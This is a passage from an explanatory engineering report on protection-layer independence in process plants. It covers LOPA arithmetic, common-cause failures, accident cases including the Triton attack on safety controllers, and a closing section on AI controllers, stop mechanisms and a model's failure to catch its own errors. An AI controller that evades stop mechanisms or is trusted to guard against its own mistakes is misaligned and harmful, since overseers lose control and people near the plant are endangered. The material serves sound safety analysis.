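Now suppose the designers leave out PT-102 and send PT-101's signal to both PIC-101 and the trip's logic solver. The other parts stay separate. PT-101 causes 0.03 of the 0.1 loop failures a year, and whenever it does, the trip can't work, because USC-102 receives the same false reading. Its probability of failure in those cases is 1. The remaining 0.07 failures a year leave the trip at its normal PFD:

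0.03 × 1 × 0.01 + 0.07 × 0.01 × 0.01 = about 0.00031 a year

The vessel bursts once in about 3,300 years instead of once in 100,000, or about 30 times as often. A LOPA worksheet that lists the trip and the relief valve at their usual values would still show 0.00001 per year.

The size of the penalty depends on the share of control failures that also disable the trip:

| Share of control failures that also disable the trip | Accidents a year | Effective risk reduction of the trip |
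|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000010 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.000011 | 91 |
| 1% | 0.000020 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.00011 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.00031 | 3 |
| All | 0.0010 | 1 |

At a share of 10%, a trip built for SIL 2 no longer performs even at SIL 1. Better safety equipment doesn't help much. If a new logic solver and valve cut the trip's PFD from 0.01 to 0.001, the accident frequency with the shared transmitter would drop from 0.000307 to 0.000301 a year.

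A shared transmitter is in constant use, so its faults are found sooner than those of an instrument used only for the trip. This can reduce only the second term of the sum, which is 0.000007. Diagnostics help more, because USC-102 can trip the plant if PT-101 fails in a way that the logic solver can recognize, such as by sending a signal outside the normal range. If diagnostics catch nine in ten of the transmitter's failures, the accident frequency falls to about 0.00004, which is still four times the figure for separate instruments. The 30% in the example must therefore count only failures that leave a believable wrong reading.

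### When the multiplication is valid

The frequency of the separator accident is the frequency of the control failure, times the probability that the trip fails given that failure, times the probability that the relief valve fails given both earlier failures. LOPA replaces each conditional probability with the layer's stand-alone PFD. The two results agree only if each layer is as likely to work during this accident as it is on average. IEC warns in Part 3 that its methods can understate the risk when users neglect common causes or the independence of the layers.

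The conditions can fail even if the layers have no parts in common. Suppose maintenance staff test the trip and the relief valve on the same day every year. Each is most likely to have a hidden fault just before the next test, so both are least reliable at the same time. Averaged over the year, the chance that both have failed is a third higher than the product of the two PFDs. If the tests are six months apart, the chance is about a sixth lower than the product. IEC covers both cases in an annex on multiple safety systems.

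People are another source of dependence. Some companies multiply the result by the probability that somebody is near the vessel, which they might set to 0.1 for a remote area. Bridges and colleagues set it to 1 if an operator goes to the vessel in response to an alarm, because the pressure rise that threatens the vessel also brings the operator there.

Plants often have layers that *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008), a conference paper, calls "almost" independent. They have separate instruments but share compressed air, electricity or cooling water. Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA can't handle layers that aren't independent, and that the analyst has to use an event tree or a fault tree. *Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers* (2018) also reports that simple tools did not handle shared components well in its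 example, a batch reactor.

Kenexis, a consultancy, does this extra work for hydrocracker reactors in refineries, where only instruments can prevent a runaway reaction that could release hydrogen and hydrocarbons. The control and safety systems together often have to reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. Kenexis builds a fault tree that follows each component's failure through both systems, so a shared part appears once and its failure disables everything that depends on it. The separator sum with the 0.03 is a small fault tree of this kind.

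### Redundant devices and the beta factor

Designers often install two or three identical transmitters in one SIF, and identical devices tend to fail together. The usual way to account for this is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s. It splits a device's dangerous failure rate, λ, into a fraction β that affects all the devices at once and a fraction 1 − β that affects them one at a time.

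Suppose either of two transmitters can trip the plant, each has a hidden dangerous failure once in 50 years, and staff test both once a year. One transmitter alone has a PFD of 0.01. If the two failed independently, the pair would have a PFD of (λT)²/3, or about 0.00013. The divisor is 3 because the tests coincide. With a β of 10%, the formula becomes:

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 = 0.0001 + 0.001 = about 0.0011

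The risk reduction factor is about 900 instead of 7,500, and nine-tenths of the remaining probability of failure comes from the common cause, so a third identical transmitter would hardly change the result. β is typically between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, and engineers lower it by using different makes, separate connections to the pipe and different technicians.

This model doesn't by itself cover dependence between the control system and the SIS. The trip calculation includes only the trip's own devices, so it leaves out a blockage that affects both PT-102 and PT-101, which belongs to the BPCS. The term βλT/2 is also wrong for such an event, because it describes a hidden fault that is present, on average, for half a test interval before a demand occurs. A blockage that makes both transmitters read incorrectly causes the demand itself, and the trip is already disabled when the pressure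 rises. Much of what the two systems share, such as a power supply, an engineering workstation or one technician's test gauge, also can't be described by a single λ, because it isn't a pair of similar devices.

An analyst can use β to estimate the missing share. If PT-101 and PT-102 are separate but identical, and 10% of PT-101's failures also disable PT-102, then 3% of all control failures disable the trip. The vessel would burst about 0.00004 times a year, four times the LOPA figure, even though the drawing shows no shared parts.

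Plants commonly use three transmitters for both control and safety, and the trip acts when two of the three agree. Kenexis sets out a strict reading of the 2004 US standard under which this isn't compliant, though the narrower 2016 wording on shared devices seems easier to satisfy. If the controller uses the middle of the three readings, one stuck transmitter neither raises the pressure nor blocks the trip. With the same failure rate and a β of 10%, an event that makes all three read wrong occurs 0.003 times a year, and the accident frequency again comes to about 0.00004 a year. Three shared transmitters do about as well here as two identical ones with separate jobs, provided that staff repair single faults promptly and the circuits that distribute the signals don't add a common fault of their own.

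### Why the control system's credit stops at ten

IEC 61511 does not allow a control system's assumed failure rate to be lower than 0.00001 per hour, or 0.088 per year, which analysts round to 0.1. If the company could assume 0.01 per year instead, the required risk reduction for the separator would fall from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, and the plant would need only a SIL 1 trip.

The floor and the cap of ten on a BPCS protection layer are both set at the point where SIL 1 begins. A company that claimed better performance would be claiming SIL 1 from equipment that its staff had not specified, tested or managed as the standard requires for SIL 1. Chambers gives this as the reason the fuel tank's high-level alarm cannot have a PFD below 0.1.

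Together, the two limits mean that when the control system causes the hazard, the control system alone can't bring the calculated accident frequency below about once in 100 years. That is one failure in ten years, reduced tenfold by the one BPCS layer that the standard allows in this case. Any further reduction has to come from outside the control system.

Staff at good sites often believe their loops do better than this. Bridges and colleagues list reasons to doubt them: the staff may not count faults they repaired before any harm, may leave out parts of the loop, and may have too few years of operation to judge from. A loop that fails once in ten years on average has a 13% chance of running for 20 years without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of a lower failure rate.

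### Where the originators think practice has gone wrong

Bridges and colleagues say that companies seldom break the independence rule on purpose, but one of them has seen companies split a single SIF into two to claim a lower PFD. For example, a SIF might have two sensors, one logic solver and two valves, where either sensor can trip the plant and either valve can stop the flow. Treated as two functions with a PFD of 0.01 each, it appears to achieve a combined PFD of 0.0001. With a β of 10%, the real PFD is above 0.001, even before counting failures of the shared logic solver. Counting two operators from the same shift as two layers is a similar error, and the originators allow only one credit per work group in a scenario.

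They also think many PFDs are too optimistic, including the 0.001 that an example table in their own 2001 book gave for a relief valve. The committee behind a 2015 CCPS guide concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more likely. Even 0.01 may be too optimistic, because many relief valves share a line with a manual isolation valve, which lets staff remove the relief valve for testing. In several company studies, staff had mistakenly left the isolation valve closed in about 1% to 4% of cases, despite a tag saying it was sealed open. The committee therefore set the PFD of a relief valve with an isolation valve at 0.1, until a site proves a lower error rate or installs something better, such as switches that prevent a startup with the isolation valve closed. If the separator's relief valve has an ordinary isolation valve, the accident frequency is 0.0001 a year and the trip needs SIL 3 instead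 of SIL 2.

Bridges and colleagues make a similar objection to SIL calculations, which normally count only instrument failures and leave out human errors, such as a technician forgetting to remove a bypass or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. Suppose a function has a calculated PFD of 0.001 but is mistakenly left in bypass 1% of the time. Its real PFD is about 0.011, so a function calculated to be at the edge of SIL 3 performs at SIL 1. They want every LOPA to use this wider boundary, and they blame the standards committees for not saying so.

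Evidence from outside this group supports much of the criticism. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, HSE asked its laboratory to examine LOPA studies of tank overfilling. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of 15 studies in detail. Most contained unsuitable or very uncertain data, and some handled dependence between causes and layers inconsistently. Others broke a cause into several small errors and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent, which can make a cause look far rarer than it is. Only one of the seven tested how the result changed with the assumptions. The reviewers took the studies at face value and knew nothing else about the sites, so they could have missed good reasons for the studies' choices as well as further errors. Most of the studies still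 recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling, which the reviewers thought was a good position.

Engineers who accept all this still disagree about how to count several BPCS functions in one scenario. Bridges and colleagues want two BPCS layers to have separate sensors, input and output cards, processors and final elements, and to share only the backplane. Marszal accepts a shared processor and still credits the pair with a combined risk reduction factor of 100. Which rule is better depends on how often the shared processor disables both layers. Two layers with a PFD of 0.1 each fail together by chance in 1% of demands. If the shared processor adds 0.1 percentage points, the pair still reduces risk by a factor of 91, which is close enough to Marszal's figure for practical purposes. If frozen outputs or a bad software change add 2 percentage points, the factor is 33. Hardware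 data can support the smaller addition but are little help in estimating failures from software changes, so the rule from Bridges and colleagues is safer for a plant whose staff often modify the control program.

The same argument has arisen over a BPCS and an SIS built on one hardware platform. Control Global's *Independent protection layer issues offer second front* describes McCrae-Steele's case that a plant shouldn't count the two as separate layers. The article's objection is that a report by Spectral Design had found one such product, DeltaV SIS, suitable for the oil company Suncor. That doesn't settle the matter, because a suitable product can still not deserve full credit in a scenario that begins with a fault in the shared platform.

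How widely to use LOPA is also in dispute. The originators expected companies to apply it to between 1% and 5% of the scenarios in a hazard study, usually the confusing ones, but some of their clients now insist on 100%. The originators think this wastes effort that a team could spend finding unnoticed hazards, and that experienced teams judge most scenarios just as well without the arithmetic. But after Buncefield, British regulators and industry recommended LOPA for overfill protection at every fuel storage site. The studies that HSE then received contained mistakes, and a common written method at least let the reviewers see them. In the experience of Bridges and colleagues, companies have tended to overestimate risk and pay for safety systems they didn't need.

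### How far to trust the result

Each failure rate and PFD in a LOPA is uncertain by about a factor of ten either way. Bridges and colleagues expect these errors to drift in the same direction rather than cancel out, because one management system covers all the equipment and people. They consider any calculated frequency below 0.0001 a year "meaningless and not supportable".

Their main evidence is a comparison with nuclear power. By their account, licensees had to show that a core meltdown would occur at most once in a million years per reactor, but the world has had eight in about 9,000 reactor-years, roughly a thousand times that rate. This is weak evidence. They give no source for the licensing figure, or for the three meltdowns that they say countries without a free press kept quiet. Their 9,000 reactor-years also leave out reactors that have closed. Applying the comparison to chemical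 plants is a guess, as they partly admit. Their underlying point, that nobody can check a claimed rate of once in 100,000 years against experience, doesn't depend on the count.

The tolerable frequencies in the Kenexis slides are 0.00001 a year for one death and 0.000001 for several. Both are below the level at which the method's originators think a result is meaningful, so a company can meet such a target on paper and have no way of knowing whether the plant meets it.

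Bridges and colleagues advise engineers to rely on the comparison between designs rather than the absolute numbers. *Implementing LOPA in a Global Organization* (2020) likewise treats LOPA as better for comparing options than for measuring risk. A comparison suits the question of the shared transmitter because the control loop's failure rate and the relief valve's PFD cancel out in the ratio between the shared and separate designs. Only the trip's PFD and the share of control failures that also disable the trip remain. If the transmitter causes 10% of the loop's failures instead of 30%, the separator with the shared transmitter still bursts 11 times as often as the one with separate transmitters.

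## How have control and safety layers failed together in real plants?

The extra risk from a shared transmitter depends on the fraction of control failures that also disable the trip. Few plants have enough data to measure that fraction, but investigators of several major accidents have traced how a control system and its protection failed together. At Buncefield, the best known of these accidents, both failed even though they shared no measuring instrument.

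### Buncefield: separate instruments, one contractor

Tank 912 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, north of London, could hold 6 million liters of petrol and had two level sensors. An automatic gauge showed the level on a control-room screen and triggered three alarms as the tank filled. Above the highest alarm level, a separate switch should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded a final alarm. The Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, which regulate such sites together as the Competent Authority, investigated for more than four years. *Buncefield* (2011), their report, contains findings they had to withhold until the criminal trials were over.

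A pipeline began filling the tank on the evening of December 10, 2005. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the level on the screen stopped changing while petrol kept flowing in. All three alarms took their reading from the gauge, so none sounded, and the supervisors usually relied on them. The switch also failed to act. At about 5:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and more than 250,000 liters had escaped by the time the vapor exploded, just after 6 a.m. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The toll might have been higher on a working day, when the industrial estate next door would have been busy.

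The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days since the tank returned from maintenance, a rate of about 50 a year. LOPA commonly assumes that a control loop fails once in ten years. A stuck gauge is dangerous only when the tank is nearly full and nobody notices, so not every failure required the switch to act. Supervisors often freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They logged only some of the faults, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

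The switch had a different fault. It had a lever that a technician could raise to simulate a full tank and set off the alarm. Returning the lever to horizontal put the switch back into service, and lowering it disabled the switch. The lower position was only for tanks that needed a low-level alarm, which Tank 912 did not. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal, but the maker, TAV Engineering, hadn't explained this to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was to prevent tampering, and they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it after a test.

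A proof test can't find this fault, because the test itself can cause it. The technician raises the lever, the alarm sounds and the switch passes, but it may stop working as soon as the technician lets go. Testing more often normally lowers the PFD, but on this tank every extra test was another chance to disable the switch. An article in the Loss Prevention Bulletin of IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, reports that maintenance tests showed the new switch working, while operating staff said it wasn't. After the accident, HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned other depots that these switches could be inoperative if the lever wasn't locked back in place.

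The same contractor, Motherwell, had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and both devices came under the same management system. The site operator evaluated its contractors on personal protection on site but not on technical ability. Nobody kept a reliable record of faults in either device. The Competent Authority found that staff relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action. In 2004 the depot had used Tank 912 for about three months with a switch that staff knew was broken. It had run another busy petrol tank without a working switch for at least nine months.

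Two other safeguards were unavailable that night. The control-room screen showed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. At least some versions of the gauging system could also compare the expected movement of fuel with the measured level and raise an alarm if they disagreed. According to a paper published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the depot had this function, but staff had apparently not set it up correctly for Tank 912. The Competent Authority attributes a similar alarm to later versions of the system. The accounts differ on whether the depot had the function, but in both, the one check that could have exposed a stuck gauge wasn't running.

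The gauge and the switch at Buncefield worked on different principles and came from different makers, so engineers looking for common-cause failures in the hardware would have found few problems. Courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The judge attributed the failings more to slackness, inefficiency and complacency than to cost cutting.

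### Bayer Institute: interlocks inside the control system

At Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, the protective functions were part of the control system. A vessel exploded during a start-up on August 28, 2008, killing two operators. The US Chemical Safety Board published its findings in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

The vessel, called the residue treater, destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide, so that the plant could burn the remaining solvent as boiler fuel. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down. When it trickles into a large volume of hot solvent, it breaks down almost immediately and a cooler can remove the heat. In a cold or nearly empty vessel it accumulates, and when the temperature rises, a large amount breaks down at once.

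The start-up procedure therefore required operators to fill about 30% of the vessel with solvent and heat it to about 135°C before adding any methomyl. Three interlocks in the control system enforced parts of this procedure by keeping the feed valve shut if the temperature was too low, the pressure was too high or the solvent was not circulating. Bayer had installed a new control system in the unit that summer. A 2005 hazard study of the old system had noted that the unit had no SIS, despite above-average hazards, and that operators could change programs and alarm settings without authorization. The study team did not recommend tightening access, and CSB found the same problem in the new system.

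The heater could bring the solvent only to about 130°C, a few degrees short of what the temperature interlock required. Some operators routinely overrode the interlock and opened the feed valve by hand, since the reaction's own heat would supply the rest. An override needed a password that they didn't have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in during start-ups so that operators could bypass troublesome safety devices. This time the operators bypassed the temperature interlock, and the programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed as well.

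At about 4 a.m. an operator started feeding the nearly empty, unheated vessel. Equipment faults upstream had kept the methomyl from crystallizing, so the feed contained up to 40% methomyl, nearly twice the design amount. Laboratory results had already shown far too much methomyl in the process, but the staff hadn't reviewed them. The night shift also didn't tell the day shift that the feed had begun. That evening the chemicals started heating themselves. The control-room operator took the rising temperature as a sign that the heater was working, but a closed valve was blocking its steam. The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator sent two colleagues to check the vent line, and the vessel burst about eight minutes later. Both colleagues died, one after 41 days in hospital.

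The bypass also defeated the relief system, even though it could open without the control system. Its designers sized it for a vessel containing no more than about 1% methomyl because they had concluded that no relief system could protect the vessel above the design limit. They relied on the interlocks and sampling to keep the concentration low. CSB estimated that the vessel held at least 40% methomyl just before the runaway began. An analyst who gave this relief system the usual PFD of 0.01 would have greatly underestimated its chance of failure, because it was almost certain to fail once staff had bypassed the interlocks and skipped the sampling. The alarm brought the two victims to the vessel, which illustrates the reason Bridges and colleagues give for not taking credit for an empty area.

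The upgrade also introduced a control fault. When the program switched from heating to cooling, it closed both sets of valves and stopped the circulation. CSB and Bayer agreed that the cooler couldn't have stopped the reaction by then, so this error didn't cause the explosion. Still, the same programming work damaged both layers, leaving an interlock disabled and putting a mistake into the temperature control.

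CSB pointed to the 2004 US version of IEC 61511, which calls for a separate safety system and for keys or passwords on bypass switches. A separate system would have made the bypass harder but wouldn't have removed the motive. An interlock set at a temperature the heater can't reach blocks every start-up, so staff would have looked for a way around it on any equipment. The 2005 hazard study team missed this because they assumed operators followed the procedure and the interlocks were always active. CSB recommended that Bayer's hazard studies examine the deliberate bypassing of safeguards, and later closed the recommendation after judging the company's action acceptable (CSB, 2017).

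### Hatch: a shared data path with a safe outcome

Two systems can also affect each other through a data link that nobody thinks of as part of either. On March 7, 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically and stayed off for 48 hours. Brian Krebs explained the cause in the Washington Post that June, citing the incident report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An engineer had updated software on a business-network computer that collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems. The software synchronized data between the two machines, so when the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the reactor's cooling water and shut the reactor down.

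Technicians at the plant knew that traffic could pass both ways between some business and control computers. The engineer who installed the update didn't know that restarting the business computer would force a reset on the control side. An AI agent with access to that business computer would have had the same unnoticed ability to affect the control side.

The trip was spurious, and the company said the emergency systems had worked as designed. The reset removed data, and the missing data triggered a shutdown, as fail-safe design requires. If the faulty link had instead supplied an old but normal-looking water level, the same connection could have hidden a real loss of water.

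### Triton: an attack on the safety controllers

In 2017 intruders used such connections to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and install malware, now known as Triton, that could change how the controllers behaved. Some of the controllers went into their safe state and shut down part of the plant because the program code in their redundant processors failed a consistency check. That December FireEye, a security company that took part in the response, judged with moderate confidence that the intruders were trying to develop a way to cause physical damage and had tripped the plant by accident.

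US prosecutors said in an indictment unsealed in March 2022 that the malware had caused two emergency shutdowns. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, has said that staff blamed the first, in June 2017, on a mechanical fault and restarted the plant. The intruders kept their access until the second shutdown, in August. A trip with no obvious cause can be evidence that somebody has altered the safety system, and staff who treat it only as lost production may miss the warning.

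Investigators pointed to two conditions that the plant could have controlled. The intruders could get from other parts of the network to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Staff had also left the physical key switch on each controller in the position that allowed it to accept a new program. FireEye recommended keeping the safety network separate from the control and business networks, and turning the key to "program" only during scheduled work.

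The safety controllers had their own processors and logic, so they were separate from the control system in the sense that IEC 61511 mainly addresses. The path between the two systems ran through networks and staff access, which a drawing of sensors and valves doesn't show. A relief valve has no network connection, so the intruders could not have reached it, but for hazards such as a toxic leak or a fast runaway reaction, a plant may have no mechanical device that is adequate on its own.

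### Adding attack to the LOPA arithmetic

A deliberate attack violates LOPA's assumption that the safety system is as likely to work after the control system fails as it was before. An intruder who has taken over the control system is better placed to attack the safety system, particularly if the two exchange data and the safety controller treats the control system as trusted. The intruder can also disable the protection first and then create the hazard.

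Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, extended the calculation to include this dependence. They used four probabilities, of which the last two describe movement across the data link:

- A<sub>B</sub>: an attacker takes over the control system directly.
- A<sub>S</sub>: an attacker takes over the safety system directly.
- A<sub>BS</sub>: an attacker who holds the control system gets from there into the safety system.
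- A<sub>SB</sub>: an attacker who holds the safety system gets from there into the control system.

The probability that an attacker holds both systems is then:

A<sub>B</sub>(A<sub>S</sub> + A<sub>BS</sub>) + A<sub>S</sub>A<sub>SB</sub> − A<sub>B</sub>A<sub>S</sub>(A<sub>BS</sub> + A<sub>SB</sub>)

If there is no link, A<sub>BS</sub> and A<sub>SB</sub> are zero and the expression reduces to A<sub>B</sub> × A<sub>S</sub>. With the values in the paper's example (0.033, 0.003, 0.0426 and 0.28, in the order of the list), the probability that both systems are compromised is about 0.0023. Multiplying each system's overall chance of being compromised gives about 0.00015, so assuming independence understates the chance of losing both by a factor of about 16.

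The worked example is a chemical reactor that can overflow. The control equipment is real, in a laboratory at Qatar University, but a computer simulates the chemical process. In the example, the company tolerates one overflow accident in a million years. The control loop fails once in ten years, three other causes each occur equally often, and an attack occurs once in a hundred years. Existing protection layers include a dike, with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, and operators who can isolate the reactor by hand, with a PFD of 0.1.

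Ordinary LOPA gives a required risk reduction factor of 113 for the trip. When Tantawy and colleagues include attack probabilities, the factor rises to about 500. Direct attacks on the safety system account for about 45% of the tolerable accident frequency, and attacks that come through the control system account for another 32%. That leaves only 23% for ordinary hardware failures, so the hardware has to be more than four times as reliable as it would need to be without attacks.

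In this example, if a direct attack on the safety system succeeds with a probability above about 0.0067, attacks alone would make the trip miss its target, even if its hardware never failed. Design changes can also raise the required factor. If designers tightened the link between the two systems, cutting A<sub>BS</sub> to 0.03, but made the safety system slightly easier to attack directly, with A<sub>S</sub> at 0.004, the required factor would rise to about 650, and a trip that achieves 600 would fall short. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the security assessment each time they changed the safety system.

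The change in risk is smaller than the increase from 113 to 500 suggests. With the same inputs, a trip built for a factor of 113 would let the reactor overflow about 1.8 times as often as the company tolerates. Since each figure in a LOPA is uncertain by about a factor of ten, nobody could detect that difference in practice. Both factors also fall within SIL 2.

The inputs are also uncertain. Tantawy and colleagues based their attack probabilities on their own penetration tests and a public vulnerability database, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to assign such numbers. Equipment makers can count failures across thousands of similar valves, but the frequency of attacks on one plant depends on who wants to harm it, and that can change within a week.

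The model probably understates the risk from attacks, because it assumes that the dike and the operators work equally well whether a fault or an attack starts the accident. Under that assumption, accidents started by an attack account for only about 3% of the tolerable frequency, and most of the added risk comes from ordinary faults that occur while the safety system is compromised. But operators usually learn of a rising level from the control system's screens, which an intruder in that system could falsify. Without credit for operators, the attack scenario's share rises to about 28% of the tolerable frequency.

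The model also treats the physical failures of the two systems as independent because industry keeps the equipment separate. At Buncefield the equipment was separate, yet both devices were out of action on the same night. Still, unlike ordinary LOPA, the method gives security engineers a limit on how easy it may be to get from the control system into the safety system.

### Larger samples

Single accidents can't show how common shared failures are. The best field data come from *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), a study by Hauge and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six offshore and onshore oil and gas facilities and looked for dangerous failures that had a cause in common. They estimated a β of roughly 10% to 20% for most types of equipment, compared with the 1% to 10% that designers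 typically use.

The difference matters for redundant devices. The pair of transmitters' risk reduction factor falls from about 900 at a β of 10% to about 630 at 15% and about 480 at 20%. Failures often involved design, the working environment or maintenance, which affect every device of the same type on a site.

These figures describe similar devices within safety systems, so they don't directly measure how often a control failure disables a trip. The reviewers also had to judge from short maintenance notes whether two failures had the same cause. But the data come from routine maintenance, so they aren't limited to failures that led to accidents. They suggest that it is optimistic to put the shared portion at 1% because two instruments are separate.

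HSE looked at a different question: when in the life of a control system the mistake behind an accident occurs. Its *Out of Control* (first published in 1995, second edition 2003) assigned a primary cause to each of 34 incidents involving control systems, in factories as well as process plants:

| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
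| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

HSE warned that the sample was too small to generalize from with confidence. Each incident was also listed under only one primary cause, although an accident like Buncefield could fit several rows. There, TAV designed the switch with an unnecessary disabled position, the depot replaced the old switch without a formal review of the change, and technicians left off the padlock. Even so, a PFD calculation can't capture the largest group, wrong specifications, and a second system built from the same hazard study can repeat the same mistake.

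Changes come second in HSE's table, and they played a large part in the cases here. Buncefield had a new type of switch, Bayer a new control system and Hatch a software update. In each case, staff changed one item without working out what else depended on it. Separate equipment makes these dependencies easier to review because each item has fewer of them, but staff still need to review them.

### What accident reports leave out

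Accident reports cover cases in which every layer failed, so they can't give a failure rate. Companies rarely publish accounts of control faults that the safety system stopped, and nobody knows how many plants run for decades with a shared transmitter and never have an accident. Comparing accident rates at plants with separate and combined systems would require knowing how many of each exist and how often their safety systems have to act, and no public record has those numbers.

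The reports do mention some earlier events that didn't end in accidents. Bayer's operators had bypassed the temperature interlock at earlier start-ups, and the vessel had not failed because it already held hot solvent. CSB learned of this only by interviewing staff after the explosion. Buncefield's gauge had stuck 13 times without an overflow. These events would have shown that the layers were weakening, but Buncefield's supervisors didn't enter the stuck gauge in the defect log, and Bayer's hazard study team seems not to have known about the heater problem.

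Hindsight can make a missing valve or an unread laboratory result look more decisive than it was. Investigators who know that a vessel exploded search for every departure from procedure, and they would probably find many of the same departures at plants that haven't had an accident, where such lapses may persist for years.

The gap is wider for deliberate attacks because intruders try to leave no sign. Staff at the Saudi plant investigated because the altered controllers shut the process down. If the controllers had kept running, the first evidence might have been their failure to trip when needed.

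## Should an AI controller carry out its own shutdown?

Suppose the separator's owner replaces PIC-101 with an AI controller, a learned model that reads PT-101 and dozens of other measurements and moves PV-101 to get more gas through the vessel. Because the model can also close PV-101, it could shut the separator down by itself. Whether it should do so depends mostly on what caused the danger.

### Stopping the process and switching off the controller

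"Shutdown" can mean stopping the process, which brings the plant to its safe state, or switching off the controller, which may leave the plant running. The process can also be stopped while the controller stays on.

Switching off the AI, like switching off PIC-101, may leave PV-101 open, so something else has to take over. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries, advises owners to make sure they can return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control.

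Designers also need to plan for how the controller responds when the SIS trips. If the SIS closes UV-102, the flow drops to zero, and a model trained to keep the flow up may open PV-101 fully. When somebody later resets UV-102, the wells discharge into the vessel through a wide-open valve. Conventional controllers can do the same, so engineers usually program them to hold or close their valves after a trip. An AI controller needs the same rule, and a signal that a trip has happened.

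If a reactor stays safe only while a controller keeps adjusting its cooling, and no other layer would prevent an accident, the controller is performing a safety function all the time. If that controller is an AI, the company would have to treat it as part of a SIS or give the cooling to conventional equipment that meets the standard.

The European Union's AI Act does not distinguish stopping an AI system from making the process it controls safe. Under Article 14(4)(e), people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This refers to the state of the AI system, not the plant, and a halted AI may leave a cooling valve nearly closed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) criticizes such requirements for rarely specifying who may stop the system, when they may do so and what counts as a safe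 state. A process plant can define a safe state more easily than most users of AI, because the company has to define one for every SIF.

### Starting a planned shutdown

An AI controller might close PV-101 over an hour because maintenance is due on the wells or a compressor downstream is starting to vibrate. PIC-101 or an operator would do much the same, and IEC 61511 treats this kind of shutdown as control. The AI performs no SIF, the plant claims no risk reduction from it, and the 50 bar trip stays in service throughout.

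Planned shutdowns still need care because a plant can be at its most dangerous while it is changing state, as the start-up at Bayer showed. A plant that shuts down once every three years also gives a model very few examples to learn from. A sensible compromise is to let the AI choose when to shut down and have a fixed program carry out the steps in an order that engineers have checked.

The model also affects how often the SIS has to act. ISO and the IEC address this in TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report puts AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system in Usage Level C, where it allows only models that finish learning before they go into service.

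The LOPA for the separator assumed 0.1 dangerous control failures a year, and a new AI controller has no operating record to justify that figure. If it caused one dangerous demand a year, the trip would need a risk reduction factor of 1,000 (SIL 3) instead of 100. The rate can also rise after commissioning, because models may become less accurate when the process changes in ways their training data didn't cover, as CISA warns.

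### Guarding against its own errors

An owner might also want the model to detect a pressure rise that it caused and close PV-101. With a PFD of 0.1, this self-stop would seem to qualify for a risk reduction factor of 10, like other functions in the control system.

A PFD of 0.1 would be an average over all demands, but what matters here is the chance that the self-stop fails when the AI itself caused the demand. Let *u* be the share of its dangerous errors that the model doesn't recognize, and *p* the chance that it fails to stop the process after recognizing one:

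probability that the self-stop fails = u + (1 − u)p

| Dangerous errors the model doesn't recognize | Probability that the self-stop fails (p = 0.1) | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.1 |

If a model fails to recognize 90% of its errors, always acting on the ones it does recognize would reduce risk by a factor of only 1.1. If an analyst credited the self-stop with a factor of 10 and so specified a SIL 1 trip for the separator, the vessel would burst about 0.00009 times a year, nine times the tolerable frequency.

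The 90% is an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect a high figure. Suppose the pipe that connects PT-101 to the vessel plugs, and the reading stays at 38 bar. The model opens PV-101 because of the false reading, and it would use the same reading to decide whether to stop. The model's confidence is a poor warning because, according to TR 5469, models that sort inputs into categories often fail silently, with wrong but confident outputs.

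The errors that reach the trip are also a biased sample, because they are mostly ones the model missed. If the model opens PV-101 too far, reads 43 bar and closes it again, that doesn't count as a demand because the pressure never got near 50 bar. A more capable model corrects more of its mistakes early, so it should cause fewer demands, but it may be no better at stopping the errors that remain. A company should therefore count the improvement as a lower frequency of the initiating cause, but no lower than the minimum IEC 61511 allows it to assume.

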